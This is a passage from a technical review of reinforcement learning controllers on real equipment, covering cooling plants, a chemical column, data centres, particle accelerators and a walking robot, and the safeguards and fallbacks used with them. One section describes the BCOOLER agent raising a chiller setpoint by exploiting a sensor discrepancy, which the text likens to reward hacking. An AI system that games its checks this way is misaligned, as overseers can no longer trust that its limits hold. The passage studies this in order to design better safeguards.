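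To improve the score, the engineers cut the networks' inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different forecasts different inputs. This sometimes made the average error worse. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps, which use a lot of power, affected total energy use. The engineers then trained only on data from BCOOLER's own time in control, discarding about ten times as much data from the conventional controller. Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each change helped because the trials were too short to run different versions side by side.

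The plants also changed while BCOOLER was learning. Dirt and mineral scale gradually make a chiller less efficient, and cleaning it restores the efficiency at once. Temperature readings drifted for months and then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Several times during the trials, engineers changed the software that turned the agent's choices into equipment commands. After any of these events, older data no longer matched the plant exactly.

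Faulty sensor data also caused problems. Some sensors stuck at one value, reported physically impossible readings or used different units from the limits set on those readings. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but staff found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or by asking why it had been removed from control.

### A chiller at 47 °F under a 45 °F limit

Luo and colleagues give an example of BCOOLER coping with a faulty sensor. Each chiller's built-in controller held the setpoint using a sensor that measured the water leaving that chiller. A master sensor on the shared supply pipe measured whether the plant stayed within its maximum of 45 °F (7.2 °C). The two sensors should have read about the same, but the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the master sensor.

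A chiller set to 45 °F produced water that the master sensor measured at 43 °F, which was colder than necessary and wasted energy. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, and the master sensor read 45 °F.

If the chiller's sensor read too high, the water really was at 45 °F and this was a useful adaptation. A fixed rule that kept the setpoint at or below 45 °F would have gone on wasting energy unnoticed. If the master sensor read too low, the water was really at 47 °F, and the plant was exceeding its limit even though every check showed it was within the limit. Luo and colleagues treat the adaptation as an improvement that BCOOLER discovered, but they do not say which sensor was wrong.

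The two cases produce identical data, so BCOOLER could not have distinguished them, and its reward favored raising the setpoint in both. An observation constraint applies to a sensor's reading, so an agent that saves money by operating close to the limit will exploit any error that lets it go further. This resembles reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend, although here the agent stayed within its written limit.

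Water that is 2 °F too warm does little harm in a building. Where a small excess would do more harm, engineers need to check the limit with a second, independent measurement that the agent does not use for control. In these plants, the engineers could compare the sensors whenever only one chiller was running, because the water at both should then have been the same temperature. The sensors disagreed, but the engineers would have needed a calibrated thermometer to find out which was right.

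### Automatic removal and manual return

The Sequence of Operations ran each plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the plant ignored them until an operator of the building's control system flipped a switch. Control returned to the conventional rules automatically in two situations:

- BCOOLER had broken a limit by more than a set tolerance.
- BCOOLER had produced no action, because of a software fault or conflicting limits.

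The Google team and Trane could each also switch the agent off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Once off, it stayed off until someone at Trane switched it back on.

This asymmetry makes sense because removing the agent unnecessarily wastes some energy until someone restores it, whereas leaving a faulty agent in charge could damage equipment or leave a clinic without proper cooling. A manual return also gives staff a chance to find the cause and stops control from switching back and forth between two programs while the fault persists.

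When its list of actions was empty, BCOOLER handed the decision to a controller that staff already knew how to supervise, which was sensible too. A program that always had to act might choose the action that broke its limits by the least, even though the limits themselves could be wrong. Because of the alternating schedule, the controller had usually run the plant within the past day or so, and a fault in it would probably have been noticed quickly.

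The building could remove BCOOLER from control for breaking a limit only after the limit was broken, so this safeguard relied on the plant changing slowly enough for the conventional controller to recover. It also relied on the sensors, and would not have removed an agent that was exploiting a master sensor with a low reading. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the building removed BCOOLER, or why, so it is hard to tell how much of the trials' safety came from this safeguard and how much from the filter.

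### What became of the systems

Public sources only partly cover what happened after the two projects. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022) reported that in July 2022 DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centres, and that Google had begun to offer a similar service to cloud customers. It is unclear whether the 2018 system still runs. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that in 2025 the company's data centres used 9% more energy than their computing equipment needed, but it does not mention AI control of cooling.

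*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the published evidence for BCOOLER consists of two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Trane has since turned to another supplier. Trane Technologies (2025) announced that it had bought BrainBox AI, which makes autonomous controls for heating and cooling, and it credits the resulting BrainBox AI Lab with its current AI Control product.

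Gao left DeepMind and in 2019 founded Phaidra with the controls specialist Katie Hoffman and Veda Panneershelvam, another engineer from the Google project, according to Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise*. Gao told Sequoia Capital that the drug company Merck had used Phaidra's system for more than two years to control the cooling at a vaccine factory in Pennsylvania, and that an initial trial in one of its chiller plants had saved 16%. Like BCOOLER, the system sends commands through the building's existing rule-based controls. GeekWire reports that Phaidra has also been working with the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Applied Digital on a method that predicts heat spikes when computing loads surge.

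## A chemical plant and a data centre where most learning came before live control

BCOOLER learned by running two cooling plants and retraining every day on the results. Engineers at a Japanese chemical plant and a Chinese data centre instead trained their agents on a simulator or old records, and let them control the equipment only after training had finished.

### A column that operators adjusted by hand

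The chemical plant, in Yokkaichi, Japan, belonged to JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The column runs on waste heat from elsewhere in the plant and makes up any shortage with steam. If the liquid level in the column is wrong, the product may fail its specification.

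Rain or a sudden change in air temperature could upset the column, so operators reset two waste-heat valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The plant had tried to automate the job with model-predictive control and with fixed rules. Both attempts failed, according to *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), a presentation for Yokogawa, which supplied the learning program.

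### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the program's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant explains that the algorithm grew out of a method for training robots with many moving parts.

Chemical plants have so many sensors and valves that ordinary reinforcement learning needs a vast number of samples and too much computation. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, describe this problem and tackle it on a simulated plant. The three parts of the algorithm's name correspond to three ways of making learning cheaper or steadier:

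- Dynamic policy programming keeps each new policy close to the last one. The new probability of an action is proportional to its old probability times exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's estimated value and η sets the size of the step. If two valve moves start at 50% each, one looks better by 1 point and η is 0.5, the better move rises only to 62%.
- A kernel is a measure of similarity. The program estimates the value of an unfamiliar situation from similar ones it has already met, so it needs fewer samples.
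- A factorial policy treats the controls separately. Ten valves with ten positions each have 10 billion combinations but only 100 individual positions. For the two valves at Yokkaichi, the reduction is only from 100 to 20.

Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) report in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* that a later version keeps improving steadily even when engineers choose its parameters badly.

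Chai says the column's agent needed only 30 to 40 learning cycles, but does not say how long a cycle lasted. The companies' announcements also leave out the reward function. A Nara professor who helped develop the algorithm says only that it drew closely on knowledge of process control. The Yokogawa consultant told Chemical Processing that the agent loses points as it moves away from the desired outcome, towards boundaries it must not cross. Such a penalty shapes what the agent learns, but only a separate limit can block a bad command once the agent is running the plant.

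### From the simulator to the valves

Thirty or forty cycles may sound few enough to run on the column itself, but the agent would have controlled the column badly in the early ones. The project instead moved towards live control in four steps, which Yokogawa (2022) and Control Global describe:

1. Simulation. Engineers built a model of the column from its design information and plant data, and FKDPP learned on that model.
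2. Checks against data. They tested the policy on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then on live readings. They checked whether control was stable and whether experienced operators agreed with the instructions. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, it went back for more training.
3. Manual entry. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.
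4. Direct control. The policy ran the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

In the third step, the policy could try new actions on the real column, but a person had to approve each one first. If the policy made a recommendation every 15 minutes, operators reviewed about 17,500 of them. The companies do not report how many the operators rejected, which would have been a useful measure of how well the simulator had prepared the policy.

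Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". During direct control, fixed rules limited the policy's commands. The plant's existing alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. Operators could switch the policy off and return to conventional control, and the companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. JSR, not Yokogawa, was responsible for evaluating the policy's safety.

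The policy still surprised operators. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody describes the agent making random moves or updating itself while it controlled the column, so the unexpected moves probably came from what it had learned in the simulator. As with BCOOLER, a command could be new to the plant without being exploratory, but this policy was fixed and learned nothing from the result.

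### Four years of operation, reported by the companies

The 35-day run produced no off-specification product and needed no manual takeover, according to Sakura. The policy resumed control after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it after almost a year of use. It had worked reliably even though outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year. By 2026, it had been in routine operation for more than four years without model-related problems, Sakura said.

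The companies also report that the column used 40% less steam to maintain its liquid level than it had under manual control. This figure does not cover the plant's total energy use. Unlike the BCOOLER team, the companies did not alternate the two methods from day to day.

Accounts differ on whether the policy changed after the first shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use despite modifications to the plant. The interview with plant staff says Yokogawa used data from the first run to revise the model, and that the new, more stable version started in April 2022. Chai lists zero model changes but also says that the model "learned new process dynamics after plant modification". Perhaps the old model would still have worked and the engineers improved it anyway. The first account would be evidence that a fixed policy can keep working after a plant changes, while the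 second describes people correcting a policy from live experience.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Yokogawa and its customer. The trade press has mostly relayed their accounts, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. Four years of routine use is still meaningful evidence, since a plant probably wouldn't keep a controller that regularly spoiled its product. But outsiders can't check how often operators switched it off, how often it reached its limits or how much of the saving a simpler controller could have achieved.

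### Learning a server room from its records

Zhan and colleagues published far more about their method, which used no simulator. Their agent learned to cool two server rooms in a large commercial data centre in China, where the servers ran a video-sharing website. They had about 20 months of records (180,000 readings) for one room and 15 months (140,000 readings) for the other. As on Google's server floor, PID controllers had produced these records, so the data covered a narrow range of settings.

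Each room had 10 or 11 cooling units, and the agent set the fan speed and water valve of each. Its reward was

r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σ ln(1 + exp(T − T_max)) − β₃Σo − β₄Σ ln(1 + exp(L − L_max)).

Here f is a unit's fan speed, o its valve opening, T a cold-aisle temperature and L the temperature of the air leaving a unit. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive, and the β weights set the importance of each term. Fan power grows with the cube of speed, so slowing a fan by 10% saves about 27% of its power. The temperature terms are penalties that rise smoothly. Before weighting, each is almost zero 5 °C below the limit, 0.7 at the limit and about 5 when the temperature is 5 °C above it. As at Yokkaichi, such a penalty discourages violations but does not prevent them.

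In offline learning, the agent learns a value function, Q, from recorded data. Q estimates the total future reward of each action, and the estimate may be far too high for an action that is missing from the records. The agent then favours that action and uses the inflated value to estimate the value of earlier steps, so the error spreads. An agent learning live would eventually try the action and correct its estimate, but an offline agent cannot.

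Zhan and colleagues therefore trained the policy to maximise

λQ − (π(s) − a)² − E,

where π(s) is the action that the policy would take in situation s, a is the action in the records, and E measures how far the predicted result breaks a rule taken from physics. The middle term keeps the policy near what the old controllers did. The weight λ determines how far it may depart from them in pursuit of reward.

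### A rule from physics

The rule is time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics also hold with time running backwards. The program learns two models of the room. One predicts the change from the present state to the next, and the other predicts the change from the next state back to the present. The two predicted changes should be equal and opposite.

Suppose a single number describes the room, and the forward model predicts a rise from 20.0 to 20.5. Starting from 20.5, the reverse model should predict a fall of 0.5. If it predicts a fall of 0.3, the mismatch is 0.2 and the penalty E is its square, 0.04. The program does the same calculation with a compressed description of the whole room. The calculation compares two predictions, so it works even for an action that nobody has tried.

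But the two models can agree and still be wrong. They would agree perfectly, for example, if both predicted that nothing would change whatever the agent did. BCOOLER's early networks made much the same mistake. Training on the records should prevent this mistake where the records show the effects of different settings, but there is less to prevent it elsewhere.

The program also had a map of which sensors and cooling units were close enough to affect one another. In tests, the map and the symmetry rule each reduced the model's prediction errors, and the symmetry rule also improved energy efficiency on a small test system. This knowledge of the room made up for some of the missing exploration.

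### Two thousand hours of live tests

Before going live, the team evaluated candidate policies on recorded data and inspected their outputs without connecting them to the equipment. The selected policies then sent commands directly to the cooling units every five minutes. Each command was the average of the policy's latest five outputs. If the output for a valve jumped from 50% to 60% and stayed there, the valve moved to 52%, then 54%, and reached 60% after 20 minutes. This reduced the immediate effect of mistaken jumps but would also have delayed necessary changes.

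The number of units under the policy's control grew during 2024. Savings are reductions in the cooling units' energy use relative to that of the servers:

| Units controlled | Live test | Saving in room A | Saving in room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Parts of three days in May | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | Six days in September | 16% | 16% |
| All | One day (A) or just over two days (B) in autumn | 21% | 20% |

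Zhan and colleagues report no violations of safety or operational limits, including the 25 °C maximum for the cold aisles, in more than 2,000 total hours of operation. How much a clean record of that length can prove is a separate question. Global Data Solutions, which employed four of the authors, helped fund the study and supported the experiments.

All these savings are relative to PID control on parts of two days in May, so the season may have affected the autumn figures. Two other comparisons also point to savings. In two consecutive 14-day runs in June and July, with four units under control, the policy used less energy than the PID controllers at every server load. When it took over all the units in autumn, energy use fell while the water temperature and server load stayed steady.

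The percentages apply only to the air-cooling units in the rooms. In room A, these units' energy use fell from 4.4% to 3.4% of the servers' consumption. The policy generally slowed the fans and opened the water valves a little more, which could have shifted work to the plant that chills the water. The team checked the water temperature and pump speed and found no noticeable effect, but it did not measure the chillers' energy use in that comparison.

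Because rival methods might not have been safe enough for the working data centre, the team compared them on a system of 22 servers and one cooling unit, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Two learning methods used little energy but let the cold aisle get too warm. One of them, conservative Q-learning, is an offline method designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar actions. Learning from records prevents accidents during training, but the resulting policy can still be unsafe.

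### A policy that was worse outside its simulator

A simulator can also mislead an agent, as a trial at the ETA Research Factory in Germany shows. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent that ran the factory's heating network, which has a boiler, two units that generate both heat and electricity, and a tank that stores heat. Every three minutes, the agent chose one of three settings for each of these four components, giving at most 81 combinations.

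Engineers had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the factory. In a two-day check, its totals were within 6% of the real figures for electricity and 5% for gas. But several of the calibrated values were at the edge of their permitted ranges, a sign that something in the model or the measurements was still wrong.

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, agent | Factory, rules | Factory, agent |
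|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the agent cost 18% less to run than the factory's rule-based controller and kept the water closer to its target temperature. In the factory, it cost 4% more and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. The live tests lasted only three days each and started with different amounts of stored heat, so the difference in cost may be due to chance, though the difference in temperature is less likely to be.

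Some of the trouble had already appeared in the simulator, where the agent kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging and never used the second generating unit. This kept the system stable but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute the behaviour mainly to missing forecasts, the weights in the reward and too little emphasis on future rewards, which more accurate physics would not have fixed.

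The factory had a fallback controller that took over if the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank left a safe range, which was 45 to 85 °C during production. The target at the top of the tank was 70 °C, so the water could be well below target without triggering the fallback. Such a safeguard protects equipment from extremes but does little about a policy that is merely worse than the old one. Control returned to the agent automatically once the temperature recovered, whereas a person had to hand control back to BCOOLER.

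Lademann and colleagues do not say explicitly why the agent did not learn in the factory. They think online learning there "appears feasible", but needs safe exploration and an agent that can learn from little data. Time alone would be a serious obstacle, because the agent trained in episodes of seven simulated days, and 100 such episodes would take almost two years in a real factory. The team plans to try offline learning next. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, released results from both the simulated and the live experiments, so others can check the data, unlike those from Yokkaichi.

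### What the agents gave up by not exploring

Keeping learning off the equipment gave people time to examine a policy before it could do any damage, and operators at Yokkaichi had six months to do this. BCOOLER's policy changed every day, so a thorough test of one day's policy would not have fully covered the next day's.

The disadvantage is that a fixed policy cannot correct itself. The agent at the ETA factory made about 1,440 decisions in its three-day test without changing its policy in response to the results, whereas an agent that learned live could have begun to adjust. A fixed policy repeats the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up, unlike exploration, which causes scattered mistakes. Staff will probably notice a mistake that happens often, but one that depends on rare conditions may first appear during a heatwave or a breakdown, when the plant is least able to tolerate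 it.

Records show what really happened, but only for actions that somebody took, while a simulator can give a result for any action but may get it wrong. For example, BCOOLER found a chiller whose temperature sensor disagreed with the one on the shared pipe. A simulator built from design drawings would normally give both sensors the same reading, so an agent trained in it would not have encountered the disagreement.

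Engineers can let an offline agent depart further from its records, but this adds some risk. Zhan and colleagues found that giving reward more weight, up to a point, improved energy savings. Some of the savings therefore came from settings further from those the old controllers had used, where the records offered less evidence of safety. If the engineers used live results to help choose the weight, they were doing a little exploration for the agent.

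They also suggest collecting new records every few months and retraining the policy on them to help it keep up with gradual changes in the data centre. But the new records would mostly contain actions that the policy already preferred. On Google's server floor, a controller that learned only from its own best guesses was the most expensive of the three, so retraining alone may not reveal what the policy has missed. Someone would have to vary the settings deliberately to find out.

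## Particle accelerators tuned by trial on the live beam

The engineers at Yokkaichi had a simulator to train their agent on, and Zhan and colleagues had many months of records. Operators of particle accelerators often have neither in a reliable form. An accelerator speeds up a beam of charged particles with electric fields and guides it with magnets, and a large one has hundreds or thousands of adjustable parts. Magnets sit slightly out of place, temperatures shift and components wear, so the design settings never work quite as intended. Kato and Mitsuka (2025) report in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* that, as of July 2025, no simulation had accurately reproduced the injection of particles into the ring at SuperKEKB, an electron–positron collider in Japan, and that the best settings changed within hours. Operators therefore change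 a setting, watch the beam and keep the change if it helps.

### Lost beam and the system that stops it

A bad setting can send particles into the machine. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, notes that excessive particle losses can damage vacuum components, make nearby material radioactive or quench a superconducting magnet, meaning it suddenly loses its superconductivity. Restarting after a stop also takes time away from experiments.

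Operators rely on a separate protection system, rather than the tuning program, to prevent this. Monitors along the machine measure losses, and the protection system cuts the beam when a reading crosses its limit, whatever the controller has commanded. It acts on measurements rather than forecasts, so an error in the controller's model cannot disable it. In the Swiss tests described below, it stopped the beam so quickly that the tuning program could not record how large the violation was. At the Canadian laboratory TRIUMF, the system in *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026) responds to a trip by inserting a Faraday cup, which catches the beam near its source.

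Turning off the beam makes an accelerator safe. BCOOLER needed a conventional controller to take over because a cooling plant has no such simple safe state. However, shutting off an accelerator's beam when losses reach a limit does not prevent damage that builds up below that limit. At SwissFEL, an X-ray laser in Switzerland, stray electrons can gradually weaken permanent magnets, so operators want to keep losses low even when they don't trigger an alarm.

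### Learning to steer at CERN in 2019

Some of the first agents to learn on a real accelerator did so at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Sample-efficient reinforcement learning for CERN accelerator control*, Kain, Hirlander and colleagues (2020) began with the electron line of the AWAKE experiment, partly because losing the beam there could do almost no damage.

On 22 November 2019, their agent controlled 11 steering magnets and read 11 beam position monitors. Its reward was the negative of the beam's typical distance from the intended path. Each episode began with random magnet settings that put the beam up to 7 mm off course, at least two to three times the usual error. At each step, the agent could change the angle by which each magnet deflected the beam by up to 300 microradians in either direction. An episode ended when the error fell below 2 mm, when the agent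 lost the beam or broke a limit, or after 50 steps.

The agent explored by adding random noise to every command. In episode n, the noise had a standard deviation of 1/(0.1n + 1) in normalised units, so it halved by episode 10 and fell to about a twentieth by episode 200. At first, the agent made the beam's path worse. After about 90 steps, it could correct most starting errors in one or two steps. Training took about 350 steps, or half an hour. Another agent from June 2020 still worked three months later without retraining.

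An agent trained only in a simulation of AWAKE did just as well on the real beamline, so the task did not require live exploration, although exploring live did show that the method was practical.

LINAC4, a 160 MeV linear accelerator, was a harder test because it had no simulator to practise on and machine protection required a tighter limit of 3 mm. The team had half a day and spent much of it adjusting the learning program so that it would not immediately hit the limits. In the successful run, an agent controlling 16 magnets learned within about 125 steps to steer the beam to within 1 mm in at most three corrections, and training ended after about 300 steps. That count excludes the earlier attempts, which also involved exploration on the live machine. Kain and colleagues do not report how often any agent lost the beam or broke a limit.

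An agent that learns from few trials is not necessarily safe. In *Causal GP-MPC*, Hirlaender, Mironova and colleagues later simulated AWAKE steering and counted how often each controller lost the beam. With very little measurement noise, a controller that had learned from 50 steps lost it in 56% of episodes. Building into the controller the fact that a magnet affects only the beam downstream of it cut this to 28%. An agent trained for a million steps in simulation never lost the beam at that noise level.

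### Safe Bayesian optimisation

The CERN agents learned about some limits by crossing them. Safe Bayesian optimisation tries to predict where the limits are and stay inside them. It is a close relative of reinforcement learning, but it searches for one good setting, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns a policy for many situations. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, used a version with these steps:

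1. Start at a setting that operators know is safe, and measure the beam.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the performance and to each safety reading. This is a statistical model that predicts the result of any setting with an error band, which is narrow near past measurements and wide far from them.
3. Rule out every setting for which the pessimistic end of any safety band is beyond the limit.
4. Among the rest, usually try the setting with the best optimistic forecast of performance. Sometimes try one at the edge of the safe region instead, to find out whether the region can grow.
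5. Measure again, update the forecasts and repeat.

The program allows a setting x only if, for every safety reading i,

μᵢ(x) + bσᵢ(x) ≤ −τ.

The readings are scaled so that 0 is the limit and −1 is no loss. As in BCOOLER's filter, μ is the forecast and σ is its spread. The factor b sets the width of the error band, and τ is a safety margin. Kirschner and colleagues set b to 1 and recommended a τ of 0.1, which keeps the pessimistic forecast at or below 90% of the limit.

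Before any measurement, the program assumes a forecast of 0 and a spread of 1 everywhere, so it forbids every untried setting. Suppose the starting setting then produces losses at 40% of the limit, which is −0.6 on this scale. If measurement noise is negligible, the forecast for another setting is −0.6ρ and its spread is √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation that the model assumes between the two settings:

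| Correlation ρ | Forecast | Spread | Pessimistic end | Share of limit | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.57 | 0.31 | −0.26 | 74% | Yes |
| 0.90 | −0.54 | 0.44 | −0.10 | 90% | Just |
| 0.80 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 112% | No |

The model predicts a loss of only 52% of the limit at the last setting, but the program rejects that setting because the prediction is too uncertain. If the program tries the middle setting and finds low losses, the prediction for the last setting becomes less uncertain, and the program may then allow it.

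### Beam interruptions at the Paul Scherrer Institute

Kirschner and colleagues tested the method on the High-Intensity Proton Accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, whose beam carries about 1.3 megawatts. The program adjusted focusing magnets to reduce beam losses around the machine and keep 224 safety signals within their limits. The team first tuned five magnets at about 5% of the normal beam current, and later tuned 16 at full current. They compared the method with ordinary Bayesian optimisation and two standard search methods, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES, none of which accounted for the safety limits.

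| Beam current | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safe Bayesian optimisation | No interruption |
| Low | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | Interruption at step 19 |
| Low | Nelder–Mead | Interruption at step 12 |
| Low | CMA-ES | Exceeded a limit, but no interruption |
| Full | Safe version, searching along the steepest improvement | Two runs, no interruption |
| Full | Safe version, changing one magnet at a time | Interruption, run ended after 110 steps |
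| Full | CMA-ES | Interruption, run ended after 50 steps |

One of the safe versions therefore tripped the protection system. The full-current tests used an earlier configuration with no margin, which merged all 224 signals into one by taking the highest. That maximum can bend sharply where one signal overtakes another, but the model assumed a smooth curve. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that either this mismatch or noise in a monitor already close to its limit caused the trip. With b at 1 and τ at 0, the program also had as thin a margin as BCOOLER's filter.

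The team also limited each step to 10% of the allowed range, which did not worsen the results. At low current, a version without this limit took about 1.5 times as long because the machine's feedback systems needed more time to settle after large changes. On SwissFEL, where the program combined 16 loss monitors into one constraint, the team observed no losses during tuning.

### When the guarantee fails

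In theory, safe Bayesian optimisation keeps every trial within the limits with high probability. This guarantee requires a safe starting point, from which the program extends its safe region. A wrong prediction can leave the program with no setting within reach that it classifies as safe. Kirschner and colleagues advise returning to an earlier safe setting when this happens.

The assumption about smoothness is harder to satisfy. Engineers choose how quickly the correlation ρ falls with distance. With the value used in the Swiss tests, ρ falls to 0.90 after a move of about 7% of a setting's range, so the program in the example could go no farther than that on its first move. If the engineers assumed a curve 2.5 times as smooth, the program would approve a first move of 18%. Kirschner and colleagues give an artificial example of this mistake, in which the overly smooth model immediately approves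 an unsafe setting.

The error bands also have to be wide enough. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) restates the theorem for SafeOpt, the original safe method. With noise-free measurements, b must equal an upper bound on the norm of the true safety function, which roughly measures how large and rough the function is. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that engineers currently cannot derive this bound from what they know about a realistic machine. Setting it too low can lead to safety violations, while setting it very high can leave the program stuck at its starting point. Engineers cannot find the right value by testing either, because the tests would also have to be safe.

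*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the bound from data and proves a safety guarantee for the result. This is an improvement, but like all safe exploration, it still depends on prior assumptions. In the Swiss tests, b was chosen for practical reasons, so their mostly safe record is evidence that the method they used works on these machines, but it does not confirm the theorem.

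### Old data and small steps in recent experiments

The standard method also assumes that the machine stays the same while the program learns. Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly old data becomes misleading on an accelerator at Los Alamos in New Mexico, in *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*. They prepared models with simulations or with records from the past week, month or three months, and used each to tune the live machine. After 50 steps, a simpler method took over, making small oscillating changes to follow the machine's drift.

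All six runs ended with losses about 20% to 30% below the starting level. In the first phase, the models with a week of records or with simulations generally reduced losses, while those with older records increased them. With three months of records, losses peaked at 23% above the starting level. The team had time for only one run per model, so the ranking is tentative, but the pattern also matters for safe optimisation, because a setting that was safe last month may no longer be safe.

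Leon and colleagues kept the experiment safe with action constraints alone. No step could change a phase by more than 0.05 degrees or an amplitude by more than 0.02%, and every setting had to stay within a narrow overall range. They set no explicit limit on losses and say routine use would need more attention to safety.

Kato and Mitsuka used similar limits at SuperKEKB in November and December 2024, while the collider was taking data. Their program searched a small region around the existing settings, moved to each new setting gradually and then shifted the region towards the best result. It tuned only three settings and triggered no beam aborts. On six of the 12 test days, the share of injected particles that the ring captured rose by more than normal fluctuations could explain. One of these improvements allowed a record beam current.

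Reinforcement learning has also continued on live beams. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) describes agents that learned from scratch to damp sideways oscillations in the KARA storage ring in Karlsruhe. Each decision took 2.8 microseconds, so 1,000 decisions would fit into about three milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene. But the agents' magnets were orders of magnitude weaker than those that caused the oscillations, which limited the effect of any one bad kick. *Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Orbit Feedback Control in NSLS-II Storage Ring* (2026) describes a controller for a ring in the United States. The controller can keep updating its model as the machine drifts. According to Anzalone, the team updated the model only once in the live test, and long runs with continuous updating have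 so far taken place only in simulation.

Anzalone's survey found that reinforcement learning deployments on accelerators handle safety with penalties, resets after violations or cautious limits on commands, and that none has a formal guarantee of safety.

### Agents that practised in simulators

The agents with the longest record of routine use at CERN trained in a simulator instead of exploring on the live beam. Wulff and Lasheen (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*, describe two that help split each bunch of protons into three in the Proton Synchrotron, which feeds the Large Hadron Collider. One trained for about 60,000 steps. The real machine allows one step every 30 to 60 seconds for experimental beams, so the same training there would have taken three to six weeks of uninterrupted beam. Operators have used the agents on demand since 2023, and since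 March 2025 the system has been able to run on its own, acting only when beam quality drops. However, one agent sometimes settled on poor settings on the real machine, so the team retrained it without the bunch-length measurements, which they suspected did not match the simulation.

Degrave and colleagues (2022) also used a simulator to train the best-known learned controller in fusion research, which then controlled the magnets of the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. The controller's success, like that of walking robots trained in simulators, reveals little about the hazards of live exploration. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) later improved the controller's accuracy and shortened the training for new tasks. On the larger DIII-D tokamak in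 the United States, the controller in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reached its targets in the first plasma discharge, without further tuning.

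## Robots, a car and a drone that learned on their own hardware

A walking robot falls over if operators cut its power, whereas they can make a particle accelerator safe by turning off its beam. Learning on its own hardware also wears a robot out, because every movement it tries puts a load on its joints, even if it learns nothing from the movement.

### Eighty minutes at a time on the Open Ant

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2 kg four-legged robot with a round body 15 cm across. It is a physical version of a simulated robot that researchers often use to test learning algorithms. The robot had to walk back and forth across a circle with a 30 cm radius, and its reward was the distance it moved in the required direction. In each trial, it started unable to walk and learned for 80 minutes.

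The team tested two algorithms in five trials each, and one of them in five more trials on a cheaper version of the robot. SARSA(λ), a simple method, chose one of eight ready-made leg movements every half second. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which uses neural networks, set the angles of all eight joints about eight times a second. The robot learned to walk in every trial, though slowly. With SARSA(λ), it reached 2 to 4 cm per second within about an hour.

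SARSA(λ) explored a lot. It used the epsilon-greedy rule with epsilon at 0.255, so about 2,400 of its 9,600 choices in a trial were random. By comparison, BCOOLER took about 1,300 exploratory actions at two cooling plants over three months.

SAC starts with a phase of purely random movement to collect initial data. The software's default was 5,000 random steps, which would be harmless in a simulator. Lupu and colleagues cut this to 2,000, or from ten minutes to four, partly because random commands could damage the robot. The robot learned about as well as with the default, so the other six minutes would have added wear for little benefit. The shorter phase removed some of the roughest exploration, but the robot kept exploring afterward because SAC's commands stay partly random.

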